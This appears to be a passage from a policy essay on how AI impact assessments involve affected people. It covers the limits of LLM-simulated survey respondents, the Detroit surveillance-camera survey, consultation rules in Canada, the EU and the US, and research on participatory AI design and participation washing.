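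The researchers also swapped the profiles, giving a model one person's answers with another person's demographic details. In reality, people earning at least $100,000 were 45 points more likely than those earning $30,000 to $50,000 to own stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account. After the swap, the typical model's answers differed by 51 points between the income groups given in the prompt but by only 2 points between respondents' real income groups, so the model was relying mostly on the income label. An assessor who asked a model about the single mother would likewise learn mainly what the model associates with the words "single mother".

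Larger models made fewer of these errors, and the best reproduced about 60% of the differences in the inequality survey. Giving a model more detail about each person may help less than expected. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports 19 studies in which models were given a person's answers to more than 500 questions. Across 164 outcomes, these "digital twins" were only modestly more accurate than the same kind of model given no personal information.

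Other tests have also found large errors for minorities. A Pew Research Center report, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), found that synthetic surveys were especially error-prone for Black adults and Republicans. In Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, the simulation missed Donald Trump's approval rating by about four points overall, but by about 15 points on average for Black and Hispanic respondents and by up to 30 for small subgroups. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) found simulation weakest for attributes based on race. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) cites a study of Singapore in which simulation was much less accurate for Malay respondents aged 35 to 44.

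An assessor can't correct for this with a fixed adjustment for minorities. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) notes that the hardest groups to simulate vary by study, with people over 65 among them in one and Generation Z in another. The direction of the error also depends on the method. Wang and colleagues found that models made groups look too similar, but Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate differences between groups.

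A likely reason is that Pew took one answer from each simulated person, while Wang and colleagues used the probabilities of all the possible answers. Suppose a model gives every member of one group a 60% chance of saying yes, and every member of another a 45% chance. The average probabilities differ by 15 points, but if the model always returns the more likely answer, everyone in the first group says yes and everyone in the second says no.

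Simulated respondents also say they are unsure too rarely. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* cites a comparison in which real people chose "not sure" 16% of the time when a question offered it, compared with 4% for simulated respondents. If most claimants have never heard of the fraud software, an assessor needs to know that, and would not learn it from simulated claimants who answer confidently.

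Wang and colleagues could test only groups large enough to show a clear difference in the original surveys. For a group such as the stateless patients of one clinic, there may be no survey to check a simulation against. A simulated persona may still be useful for finding a harm that nobody had considered, provided the assessor then asks real people about it.

### The cameras in Detroit

Real respondents can be hard to interpret too. In Detroit, the largest Black-majority city in the United States, businesses such as gas stations and liquor stores can join Project Green Light by buying cameras that send live video to the police. In return, they get priority when they call for help. The police can also use facial recognition with the system, which had more than 900 sites in 2024. *Perceptions of Policing Surveillance Technologies in Detroit* (Lu, Moy and colleagues, 2024) combines a 2022 survey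 of residents with more than two years of fieldwork on the city's Eastside.

A total of 2,339 residents completed the survey, and the researchers analysed the answers of 1,908. One question was whether more of the cameras in their neighbourhood would make them feel less safe, make them feel more safe or have no effect. The paper gives averages and standard deviations. Because only three answers were possible, these determine roughly how many people chose each one:

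| Effect of more cameras | Less safe | No effect | More safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| Black respondents | 3% | 38% | 59% |
| Other respondents | 6% | 43% | 50% |
| Black women aged 60 or over | 2% | 29% | 69% |

Local organisers, many of them in Black-led coalitions, oppose the surveillance. One campaign, "Green Chairs, Not Green Lights", encourages people to sit on their porches and look out for one another. A city official could use the survey to argue that the organisers do not speak for Black Detroiters, especially older women.

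Lu and colleagues warn against reading the survey as public support. Their fieldwork involved 22 Black residents, 19 of them women and most of them poor, with an average age of 61. Many doubted that a camera would stop an attack, though it might provide evidence afterwards. They knew that facial recognition makes more mistakes with Black faces, and some hoped it would improve. They also felt that the city had abandoned their streets, so they saw even a flawed camera as a sign of attention. One resident said, "I'd rather have them than not have them," an attitude the researchers call "better than nothing".

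The warning is sound about the survey's wording, which asked how people would feel without mentioning the price or anything else the money could buy. Respondents also did not show the same enthusiasm for facial recognition. Their average comfort with its use in police investigations was 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 4, exactly the midpoint, and Black respondents did not differ significantly from others.

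But 22 people cannot establish what the 1,908 meant, and the researchers found them through two community organisations. The first author had also taken part in organising against surveillance, as the paper discloses. Residents who consider the cameras "better than nothing" are also expressing a preference, and they would lose something they wanted if the organisers got the cameras removed and the city put nothing in their place. Alcoff's advice therefore applies both to researchers who explain what residents really think and to officials who cite residents as supporters. Lu and colleagues have a historical reason for caution, since politicians used Black Americans' favourable survey answers about policing to build support for the 1994 crime bill.

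The survey also left people out. Only 9.3% of newly invited residents responded, and the researchers excluded non-binary people because there were fewer than eight of them. It is unclear whether Táíwò's description of better-off spokespeople fits the organisers. They may well know more about wrongful arrests than most residents do, which would make them useful witnesses even if they were a small minority.

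An assessor should not infer a single community view from this evidence. They could test some of the disagreement by asking a new random sample to choose between more cameras and other uses of the same money. The president of one block club, for example, wanted a dog park, a place for children to play basketball and a community garden. If most people still chose cameras, the "better than nothing" reading would look much weaker.

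The rest of the disagreement is about values, and the assessment should record it without resolving it. By the time Lu and colleagues wrote, facial recognition had contributed to the wrongful arrests of three Black people in Detroit. Most respondents also expect to feel safer with more cameras. Neither diminishes the other, so the assessment should list both the harm and the feeling of safety, and say who experiences each and how the assessor found out. It should also treat the cameras and the facial recognition separately, since the city could keep one without the other. Someone with authority from the residents should make the decision, such as the city council, which has its own process for deciding on surveillance technology.

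## What the law requires assessors to ask affected people

Few assessors will commission a survey like Detroit's unless they have to. The laws that might require one can be compared by whether the assessor must identify the people affected, whether the assessor must ask them anything, whether anyone must respond to what they say, and whether they can stop the system. Each step gives affected people more power than the one before, much as on Arnstein's ladder, and most laws go no further than requiring assessors to ask.

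### Canada's questionnaire

The Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2019) requires federal departments to complete and publish an algorithmic impact assessment before they start using an automated decision system. Departments fill in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risks and 41 about what the department does to reduce them. The official in charge of the programme is also responsible for the assessment. The Secretariat, a central agency that sets rules for other departments, oversees compliance.

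Several questions in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) could help a department notice people it would otherwise miss. It has to state:

- whether some clients or groups of clients will suffer the most significant negative impacts
- how badly the system could affect people it wrongly includes or overlooks
- whether it could harm people not to be subject to the system
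- whether clients, their representatives, the media or auditors have already complained about the existing service
- whether it considered a process without automation

The second question should lead the department to consider the widow whom the heating-grant software never finds. The last question partly addresses the problem Goodin raised, because the department has to think about what else it could have done. The department must also explain a "no" to the first question, so it can't just tick a box to say that nobody will suffer more than anyone else.

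The directive's weak point is that it covers decisions about "clients", a word that excludes a claimant's child or a data labeller abroad. A question about the environmental effects of developing and running the system might cover residents near a data centre, but most of the form concerns people who have a file with the department.

In the section on consultation, the department first names the federal offices it has consulted and then chooses from a list of outside groups. "Clients or their representatives" is one of eleven options, alongside industry, academia and the general public. A tick there doesn't show whether officials met 50 claimants or telephoned one lawyer. Two further questions cover whether the department consulted the clients most affected by the system, and whether it consulted the clients or communities that the system will harm. It may answer "no" or "unsure" to either,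 but then has to explain why. It also has to describe any significant concerns that people raised and how it dealt with the feedback.

Canada therefore has a "comply or explain" rule. A department can complete the form without consulting anyone, but it must publish its reasons, which a journalist or a charity can then dispute. It must report on the feedback to readers of the form, but not to the people who gave it. The questionnaire gives those people no way to stop the system, although it includes a question about whether they can challenge an individual decision.

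The 2023 version of the directive requires departments to consult their lawyers and qualified experts, but its main text does not require them to consult clients. In guidance on the expert reviews, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2025) recommends including affected groups "where possible" for all but the lowest of the four impact levels.

### What consultation does to the score

The answers about risk add up to a raw impact score of at most 169, and the answers about mitigation add up to at most 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points may deduct 15% from its raw score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level, from Level I (up to 25%) to Level IV (above 75%). Higher levels bring stricter requirements, including more human involvement in decisions.

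The department can earn the whole deduction without consulting anybody. The deduction requires 62 of the 77 mitigation points. Consultation is worth at most 10, and the department can get the other 67 from its answers about matters such as audit trails and data quality.

Consultation can still lower a system's impact level. Suppose a system has a raw score of 95, or 56%, which puts it at Level III. The department has 55 mitigation points from its other answers, too few for a deduction. Another seven points for consultation would bring it to 62 and reduce the system's score to about 81, or 48%, which is Level II. The scoring tables do not show how the ten points for consultation are divided among the answers, so it is unclear whether consulting claimants earns more than consulting professors. Either way, consulting people can lower the risk score, which is odd if those people said the risk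 was high.

Under the instructions, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since a safeguard that nobody can confirm earns no credit. But on risk questions, a department that doesn't know what happens to the people its system overlooks would enter "little to no impact", which makes the system look safer. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, warns that scores from tools like this one can create risks of their own when people misinterpret them.

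The timing has a similar flaw. A department completes the form at the start of the design phase, and the result guides how much consultation it must do later. Staff may therefore estimate how much a system could hurt people before speaking to any of them. They complete the form again after the system is built but before it launches, and this is the version they publish.

### Four published assessments

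Published assessments show how departments have answered the consultation questions. The four below are not a random sample, and at least three used an older form with no question specifically about the people most affected.

| System | Outside groups the department listed | Were the people subject to the decisions among them? |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting visitor visa applications | Academics and immigration lawyers, among others | Not mentioned |
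| Sorting work permit applications | Academics, immigration lawyers, unions, other governments | No |
| Recalculating unemployment benefits | None | No |
| Clearing a backlog of federal pay cases | Unions | Through their unions |

In all four cases, the department predicted "little to no impact" on people's rights and freedoms.

The pay case is the most defensible of the four. PSPC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)*, from the department that runs the federal payroll, describes a prototype assistant that looks up rules and salary data for the staff who correct pay errors. The public servants waiting for their money belong to unions, which have the authority to speak for them, as the Norwegian metalworkers' union did for its members. Staff who would use the assistant had also been consulted, so both groups had some voice. But the department called its clients particularly vulnerable and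 planned no process for them to challenge a decision. The mitigation score was still high enough to reduce the impact score from 54 to 46.

The unemployment case is more worrying. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* concerns software that predicts whether recalculating an old claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department can then close claims with no predicted change, which saves a good deal of work because about 300,000 recalculations arise each year. It reports that the model identifies claims with no change at a rate of 90%. It acknowledges that, in the worst case, someone owed more money has their claim closed.

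Nothing happens to that person, just as nothing happens to the widow. Officers will redo the calculation if a client asks about the file, and they spot-check some closed claims at random. But the department rated the system Level I, and the directive does not require it to notify people at that level, so most clients would have no particular reason to ask. The department said that people claiming unemployment benefits are not particularly vulnerable. It justified its low ratings for rights and for dignity with the same two sentences about reducing the backlog. If it had talked with a few claimants, it might also have described how an underpayment affects a household.

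IRCC (2023), Canada's immigration department, reasoned that its work permit tools cause no negative impacts because they can approve an applicant's eligibility but never refuse it. Officers still make every refusal and every final decision, which is a real safeguard, but the department's reasoning leaves out people whose applications the tools classify as complex. These applicants may wait while others go ahead, or they may benefit because officers have more time for them. IRCC doesn't state in its assessment which of these happens, and applicants can't find out because the department keeps the sorting rules secret to protect the immigration system.

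Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, compared the department's similar assessment for visitor visas with what applicants wrote on Reddit. They collected 3,227 posts from five forums about Canadian immigration, used software to group them by topic, and closely read the groups on visitor visas, about 5% of the total. Applicants compared waiting times, which had grown from about 210 days to 390 or more. A pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for a birth in November, but they had already been refused a visa, and she was afraid that a second refusal would count against them later. Another writer said a friend had been refused for lack of funds after declaring C$1,500 for a four-hour stopover.

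These posts show that waiting itself harms applicants. The assessment had no place for that harm because it rated the effects of the decision. Das and colleagues call this one of three asymmetries between the official account and the applicants' experience. The other two are that applicants have to guess at the criteria and that the same rules burden people differently depending on their passports. Immigration lawyers could have told the department some of this, though they know best the applicants who can pay them. The posts do not show that the sorting software delayed or refused anyone. They also come from people who use an English-language forum, and deleted posts are missing.

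### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires certain deployers of high-risk systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Article 27 applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance. A welfare office that uses software to detect fraud would normally have to do one. The office must describe how and how often it will use the system, which categories of people and groups the system is likely to affect, and what specific harm each may suffer. It must also set out who will oversee the system and what it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain.

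Article 27 of the EU AI Act clearly requires assessors to identify affected people, including those who aren't clients, such as a benefit claimant's children. But assessors connect each group to risks of harm rather than directly to its rights, so *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) describes the article's assessment of rights as only indirect. An office could list "delayed payment" as a harm without asking whether families have a fair chance to contest the delay.

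Article 27 does not require the office to consult anyone. Recital 96, part of the Act's introductory text, says that deployers could involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations where appropriate. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties. The office must send its results to a regulator but does not have to send them to the people on its list.

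The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older European law, has stronger wording. It requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) when an organisation plans to handle personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. The organisation must seek the views of those people or their representatives "where appropriate", but it decides what is appropriate. For *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments*, Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra (2026) interviewed 26 privacy professionals from 17 countries, most of them European. One of their main findings was a perceived neglect of the interests of the people whose data organisations handle. They found their interviewees through professional networks, so we can't tell from the study how widespread the neglect is. Still, the interviewees carry out or oversee the assessments, and they have little reason to exaggerate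 this failing.

For *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights drew on interviews with developers, deployers and experts in fields such as asylum, policing and public benefits. Interviewees generally knew about data protection and, to a lesser extent, discrimination, but paid much less attention to other rights. If organisations treat a FRIA as a longer privacy assessment, they will probably overlook the same rights.

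A change to the AI Act makes this more likely. On 7 May 2026 EU negotiators agreed on an "omnibus" of amendments that would let deployers refer to parts of an existing DPIA, provided they still meet every requirement of Article 27. In EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), nine campaign groups that opposed the whole package welcome the decision to keep the FRIA despite industry pressure to remove or replace it. They accept that referring to the DPIA could save pointless duplication, but fear that some deployers will cite it and do little else.

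The difference between the two assessments matters a lot for unnoticed groups because a DPIA starts from the people whose data an organisation handles. Someone who is missing from the records, like the widow, is left out at the first step.

The agreement also postpones the duties for high-risk systems in areas such as welfare, policing and employment to 2 December 2027. Article 27 contains one of those duties, so it should apply to new welfare systems from then. The full set of duties may not apply to systems already on the market by that date unless someone modifies them substantially, and public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. A city that buys fraud software in autumn 2027 might therefore use it for almost three years before it has to list the people affected.

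A new Article 4a lets organisations use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, in more circumstances to detect and correct bias. They must show that they need the data, limit its reuse, keep it secure, document what they do and delete the data afterwards. EDRi worries that the practice will become routine, and that it now extends to systems outside the high-risk category, where regulators have less oversight. The rule could help an office discover that its software makes more errors about Roma claimants, but the office could do this without speaking to any of them.

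### The Council of Europe and the United States

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has published the most detailed official method for involving affected people. Its 2024 HUDERIA methodology has four parts: an analysis of the system's context, a process for engaging stakeholders, an assessment of risks and impacts, and a plan to reduce them. In the second part, assessors identify who may be affected, consider how their own backgrounds limit what they see, and choose a suitable way of involving people. This comes close to what critics of impact assessment want, but HUDERIA is only voluntary guidance. The Council's binding treaty on AI requires states to ensure that risk assessments take account of the perspectives of people whose rights may be affected, but only "where appropriate".

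American federal policy has moved the other way. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget, which directs federal agencies, issued memorandum M-24-10. It required agencies using AI that could affect people's rights to consult affected communities, including underserved ones, and use the feedback in their decisions. If an agency using fraud software couldn't sensibly consult the individuals it was investigating, the memorandum let it consult a representative group instead.

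Its replacement, M-25-21 of April 2025, keeps a duty to seek feedback but directs it at end users and the public. In a welfare office, the end user is the investigator who reads the scores. A claimant is only a member of the public, whose feedback counts no more than that of a taxpayer who thinks the office pays out too much. An agency could satisfy the new wording with a staff survey and an open web page, and still not hear from the people whom notice and comment periods have always missed.

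Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, relied instead on individuals to challenge decisions. Deployers of high-risk systems did not have to consult anyone beforehand, but they had to assess the risk of discrimination and tell people when a system played a substantial part in a decision about them. If the decision was unfavourable, they had to give reasons and let the person correct the data and appeal. These rights would have helped the Robodebt claimant who earned nothing in May, but not a claimant too frightened to complain.

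| Instrument | Identify affected people? | Ask them? | Answer them? | Can they stop the system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's 2025 questionnaire | Yes, mainly clients | Yes, or explain why not | Describe publicly how feedback was handled | No |
| GDPR | Yes, people whose data is used | Where appropriate | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Yes | Optional | No | No |
| HUDERIA (voluntary) | Yes | Yes | Yes, as guidance | No |
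| US memorandum M-24-10 | Yes | Yes | Use feedback in decisions | No |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | In the impact assessment | Users and the public | Use feedback in decisions | No |
| Colorado's 2024 act | Groups at risk of discrimination | No | Only in individual appeals | No |

The last column shows whether affected people can collectively stop a system, and none of the laws in the table gives them that power. People may still be able to sue, as the organisations in the SyRI case did, but that right comes from other laws. Some cities go further. In Oakland, California, for example, the surveillance ordinance sends new technology to a citizens' commission and then to the elected council.

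### From stakeholders to rights-holders

In *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, the legal scholars Kaminski and Malgieri see these provisions as part of a broader shift. Privacy law has long protected individuals, but recent laws in the United States and the EU increasingly recognise harm to groups and give affected groups some part in governing AI and data. They want to go further by treating affected people as rights-holders instead of stakeholders, and by recognising several forms of a group right to contest AI systems.

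The change of name would matter in practice because claimants who are only stakeholders can do little if the welfare office decides it isn't appropriate to ask them. If they had a right to take part, they could complain to a regulator or a court that nobody had asked them. That regulator or court would be the forum that Metcalf and colleagues found missing from so many assessments. A group right would also suit cases like Rotterdam's, where the single mothers could together have demanded the results for everyone.

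A right that belongs to a group would help some groups much more than others. The tenants of flat 4A could not exercise it because they don't know they are in the group. Detroit's residents, who disagree about the cameras, would have to settle who may invoke it. One answer is to let several organisations bring a challenge but let none of them consent on everyone's behalf. A challenge only requires the deployer to justify itself, so an unrepresentative organisation would do less damage by challenging than by consenting.

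The most common objection to any such duty is the burden it adds. A European city with a new welfare system may already need a DPIA and a FRIA, and the professionals whom Wairimu and colleagues interviewed were concerned about "assessment fatigue" and discussed combining the assessments. That seems sensible for the paperwork, and it could even free up time for better consultation, since an office would have to ask claimants only once. Canada demands more of systems with a higher impact level. This is reasonable in principle, but it depends on officials getting the level right before they have asked anyone, and the unemployment case suggests that they may set it too low. Allowing outsiders to dispute the level would be an easy way to correct this.

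Delay is a more serious objection than critics of impact assessment usually admit, because it can hurt the people consultation is meant to protect. Canada's pay assistant deals with cases more than a year old. PSPC reports that it has cut the time staff spend on one type of case by an average of 22%, so somebody who used to clear 100 such cases could clear about 128 in the same time. Six more months of meetings would make people wait six months longer for pay they are owed. This objection is strong for a tool that mostly helps people and whose mistakes staff can correct. It is much weaker for fraud software, because consultation keeps officials waiting, while the software's mistakes keep families waiting for money. Consultation also need not cause delay if officials talk to claimants while they are still designing a system.

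The third objection is that the requirements are vague. Phrases such as "affected communities" and "where appropriate" leave even honest officials unsure when they have consulted enough people, and make it easy to consult very few. A definition is unlikely to fix this, because the tests of who is affected treat a child, a labeller or a neighbour so differently. Canada's newer questions may help, because they require a department to say whom it expects to harm, whether it consulted them and, if not, why not. If a department says it could not identify any members of a group, a claimant from that group who reads this can offer to be consulted.

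## Who has taken part in AI design, and how much say they had

Because the law rarely requires consultation, most of the evidence about it comes from people who chose to do it, mainly researchers and software teams who invited others to help design an AI system. Design is separate from assessment, but a team that hears about a harm while designing a system can still prevent it, or at least record it. Surveys of this work seem to contradict each other. According to one, participants hardly ever influenced what a system was for, while according to another, they usually did.

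### Eighty papers that claimed participation

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) reviews 80 research papers from computing and AI conferences that describe using participatory methods to design an AI system. It sorts what participants did into four levels. For example, a welfare office would "consult" claimants by asking them to rank options it had prepared, "include" them by letting them discuss those options, and "collaborate" with them by drafting new options together. Claimants would "own" the process if they also settled which questions to ask and how to decide them.

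Most of the projects only consulted people:

| What participants could do | Projects, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Influence the user interface | 80 |
| Influence the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Influence the model, such as its features or decision thresholds | 8 |
| Take part throughout the project | 3 |
| Rule out using AI | 0 |

Of the 68 projects that asked about preferences or values, through methods such as surveys, interviews and role play, 57 asked only once.

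People who never see an interface gain little from having a say in its design. In fraud software, the interface is the screen investigators use, so a team could redesign it carefully without ever meeting a claimant.

The zero in the table is partly because Delgado and colleagues included only papers that described the design of an AI system. If residents had talked a team out of using AI, there would probably have been no such paper to find. The review therefore can't show that nobody ever refuses, although the interviews are consistent with that. The 12 interviewees, who had all written papers in the review, said that people could often discuss how an organisation would use AI but not whether it would.

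Most interviewees wanted to do more. They blamed short deadlines, uncertain funding and managers' targets, and one admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours of somebody's time. Project leads chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects, and only six projects found them through an established relationship with a community. Some projects used stand-ins: teachers for children, actors for patients, and a company's own staff for the demographic groups they belonged to. One researcher, whose team had started with the people it could easily contact, said that those it left out were "the end goal of who we want to like benefit".

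### An atlas that seems to disagree

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) presents a public atlas of 131 participatory AI projects. It classes 39 as community-led, 26 as co-design and 22 as participatory governance, but only 6 as public consultation. Participants helped frame the problem in 85 projects, took part in governance in 72 and took part in evaluation in 57. They helped train a model in 16 projects and develop one in 9.

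As percentages, the two sets of results look like this:

| Where participants had influence | 80 papers (2023) | 131 projects in the atlas (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| The system's purpose, or the problem it addresses | 10% | 65% |
| The model | 10% | 12% in training it, 7% in developing it |

So they roughly agree about the model, which participants seldom influence, and disagree about the purpose.

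Much of the disagreement comes from the atlas's rule for including projects. Mushkani includes a project only if public documents describe a way for affected people, community representatives or frontline staff to influence decisions about it. Testing a product on users is not enough. Many of the projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed would probably be excluded under this rule. The rule also explains why the atlas contains so little public consultation.

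The share of participatory projects that give people a say over the problem depends on which projects are counted. Suppose the organisers of 500 projects call them participatory. In 50, participants help decide what problem the system should solve. In another 25, they have influence only later, perhaps over how the organisation monitors the system. In the other 425, organisers collect opinions without committing to use them. A review of all 500 would correctly report that 10% gave people a say over the problem, while an atlas that included only the 75 projects where participants had a route to influence would correctly report 67%.

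Practice may also have improved. The atlas focuses on public, civic and humanitarian work, and 96 of its projects began in 2021 or later. But the two studies applied different tests, so comparing them can't show how much has changed.

Mushkani marks 24 records as needing further review. Even if all 24 were among the 85 projects that involved people in framing the problem, removing them would still leave a majority that did so (61 of 107, or 57%).

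It is less clear what influence means in practice. The atlas keeps some borderline cases because the documents imply participation, for example where a city lists a system in a public register with documented oversight. People may have a way to influence such a system that no one has used. Frontline staff also count, so a hospital project could qualify by involving nurses but no patients.

The atlas also has gaps. North America and Europe account for 65 of the projects, Africa for 16, Asia for 11, Latin America for 7 and Oceania for 5, while the rest are global or span several regions. The searches covered mainly English and German sources, and a project with a communications officer is easier to find than one that a village runs by word of mouth. Mushkani warns that the atlas is not a census, so although it is good evidence that communities can lead AI projects, it is a poor guide to how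 often this happens.

### Who gets an invitation

A community-led project may still leave out the people with the most to lose. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) examines how 37 AI projects recruited participants and draws on interviews with five researchers about their experience. Each project could involve several groups. Twenty-four involved people who use a system's output, 23 involved people who create or label its data, and only 14 involved people the system makes decisions about. In fraud software, the three groups would be the investigators, the labellers and the claimants, respectively.

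Researchers began the recruitment in 24 projects and participants did so in five. The appendix to *RelAItionship Building* also counts the methods they used, and each method has likely blind spots:

| Method | Projects, out of 37 | Who it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Through organisations, such as charities, universities and employers | 22 | People who avoid organisations or don't know of them |
| Advertising, from websites and crowd-work platforms to radio and bus stops | 17 | People who don't see the notice or realise it concerns them |
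| Personal networks | 10 | Anyone the researchers' contacts don't know |
| Events, such as conferences and village meetings | 6 | People who can't travel or take the time off |

Kim and colleagues deliberately chose a varied set of projects, so these numbers don't represent AI projects in general. They took many of the projects from earlier reviews, including the one by Delgado and colleagues, and stopped looking when they found no new ways of recruiting. On Delgado's scale, ten of the 37 projects let at least some participants own the process. This is a much better result than in Delgado's review, but a search for variety would tend to find such cases.

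Published papers probably understate how much researchers rely on personal contacts to recruit participants. All five interviewees relied heavily on them, compared with ten of the 37 projects as described in the papers, and 20 projects did not document how they had recruited every group. The interviewees may be unusual, because Kim and colleagues chose researchers they already knew. Still, researchers could plausibly report recruiting through a charity without mentioning that they had a friend who worked there.

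The interviews also show why some groups are left out even when researchers want to include them. A colleague of one interviewee emailed dozens of local non-profits and got no collaborations. Another interviewee left out a group because approvals and other logistics could have added years to the study, and regretted it. A third said researchers always work "in the wake of" whatever their university has already done to a community. An assessor from a welfare office would have the same problem, and it would probably be worse because the office can stop people's payments.

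### When an organisation takes part

If most recruitment goes through organisations, how much say those organisations have also matters. Lin, Karusala and colleagues (2024), in *Come to us first*, interviewed 16 people from charities, international bodies and government services that had worked with technical teams on "AI for social good". Many had expected a working tool, but only two of the 14 projects reached deployment. These produced a chatbot that answers farmers' questions and software that uses a simple linear regression to spot misinformation during elections.

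Funding strongly influenced which projects went ahead and how long they lasted. One organisation offered a technology company several ideas, and the company funded one that was not the organisation's priority. The grant paid for three months of work by a student team, which published a paper about its model, but nobody used the model. Another organisation measured grass at about a thousand points to train a model of grassland quality, but support ended after a year without a usable product. These organisations took part by contributing data, local knowledge and a great deal of labour, but they had little control over what the work was for or when it stopped.

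Lin and colleagues conclude that community organisations should help to lead projects from the start, noting that these organisations initiated both of the projects that reached deployment. This evidence is suggestive but weak. Interviewees had initiated seven of the 14 projects on their organisations' behalf, so even if who initiated a project had no effect on whether it was deployed, both deployed projects would be among those seven nearly a quarter of the time by chance.

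The two-in-14 figure may be too low, since some projects were still running when the interviews took place in 2023 and may have reached deployment since. It may also be too high, because Lin and colleagues found the projects through public websites and reports in English, which probably favours the better-funded ones. A project can also stop because participation worked, as when an organisation rejects a bad tool. But in the cases described here, projects usually stopped because the funding ran out or the researchers had what they needed for a paper.

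Even the organisations that led their projects were stand-ins for the people the projects were meant to help. Lin and colleagues interviewed staff, not the farmers, refugees or patients themselves.

### Inside the companies

Companies build many of the systems that public bodies buy, but they publish much less about whom they involve. In *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed nine people working in commercial AI labs and three outside experts. They concluded that participation was piecemeal, gave participants no power over decisions and had little lasting effect on the labs.

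The method interviewees mentioned most often was consulting people outside the company, who were generally experts in a field rather than members of the public. Nobody clearly had the job of involving the public, and those who tried had to justify the cost to colleagues with other priorities. One interviewee recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants.

Groves and colleagues sent 47 direct invitations for this sample, and several of the people who accepted were already interested in participation. That bias makes the result more convincing, because people interested in the subject should have known of good examples in their own companies if there were many. However, the interviews are old for this industry, as they ran from September 2022 to January 2023, when ChatGPT was just reaching the public.

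*Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compared 56 guidance documents on responsible AI with a survey of 130 practitioners and ten interviews. It found that involving stakeholders is already common in commercial software development, but mainly for business reasons. A business has good reason to listen to its customers, but the customer for welfare fraud-detection software is the welfare office. A developer could therefore follow its commercial interest without ever speaking to a claimant.

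Foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build their products, make participation harder. The labs' staff told Groves and colleagues that participants give clearer answers about a specific product than about a technology with no settled use. A developer cannot ask welfare claimants about a fraud score if it doesn't know that a welfare office will build one on its model. The office can ask them, but by then it can change only its own use of the model. The developer and the office can each reasonably say that the other should have consulted the claimants.

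*Participatory AI* cites work that identifies three further conflicts between participation and commercial development. Companies centralise development, while participation spreads it out. They prefer a public they can define and count to one that forms by itself around a grievance. They also value public input for its benefit to the product rather than for its own sake. The preference for a countable public matters most for unnoticed groups, because a company can recruit a thousand people who match the national census and still miss the few dozen who have already organised because a system harmed them.

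Some developers have consulted the public about general-purpose models. *The Right to AI* (2025), which Mushkani co-wrote, compares nine participatory projects, including Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, which sought outside input on the principles a model should follow. It finds that many such projects share knowledge more than power. This judgement rests on a few selected examples, so it can't show how often foundation model developers involve the public.

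Outsiders may find it increasingly hard to check whether AI companies consult anyone. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a comparison of what developers disclose, asked 23 companies for reports and received seven. The year before, 14 of 19 had taken part. The 2025 list included Chinese companies for the first time, which may account for some of the missing reports, but seven of the 14 earlier participants also did not submit one. The index covers disclosure in general, so a missing report doesn't mean that a company consults nobody. Groves and colleagues' interviewees gave other reasons for not disclosing, saying that their methods might count as intellectual property and that publicity about participation could harm the company's reputation.

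### Participation washing

Critics accuse an organisation of "participation washing" when it involves people to make its decisions look fair but gives them no real influence over those decisions. Sloane, Moss and colleagues warn against this in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), which distinguishes participation as work, as consultation and as justice. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) gives examples of each. People take part through work when a company trains a model on their data without consent or payment, and through consultation when it holds a single focus group. Participation as justice requires a lasting relationship that benefits both sides, in which a community helps decide whether the model should be built at all.

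The word "participation" can therefore cover almost anything. One of the 37 projects in the recruitment study is ImageNet, a huge collection of photographs that crowd workers labelled. Katie, who labelled pictures of border crossings without knowing what the labels were for, also participated in this sense. Sloane and colleagues want designers to recognise such contributions as work. That would help with pay and credit but would not give the workers any say over the system.

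Some researchers reply that limited participation is still worth having. One of Delgado and colleagues' interviewees defended the two-hour session as "better than nothing". Evidence cited in *Co-Producing AI* (2025) supports this view. Studies in fields such as logistics, agriculture and clinical decision-making suggest that systems can perform better when frontline users help to design them, and that these users notice risks that developers miss. *The Right to AI* adds that early involvement can reveal cultural or ethical problems before they become hard to fix.

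The critics can accept all of this, because participation can improve a product without dividing power more fairly. American companies adopted participatory design for office technology in the 1970s and 1980s, and according to *Power to the People?*, it improved the products but was very unlikely to empower the people who helped. Participation that only improves the product is still valuable in an impact assessment, because people who have no vote can tell an assessor about a harm in a two-hour meeting.

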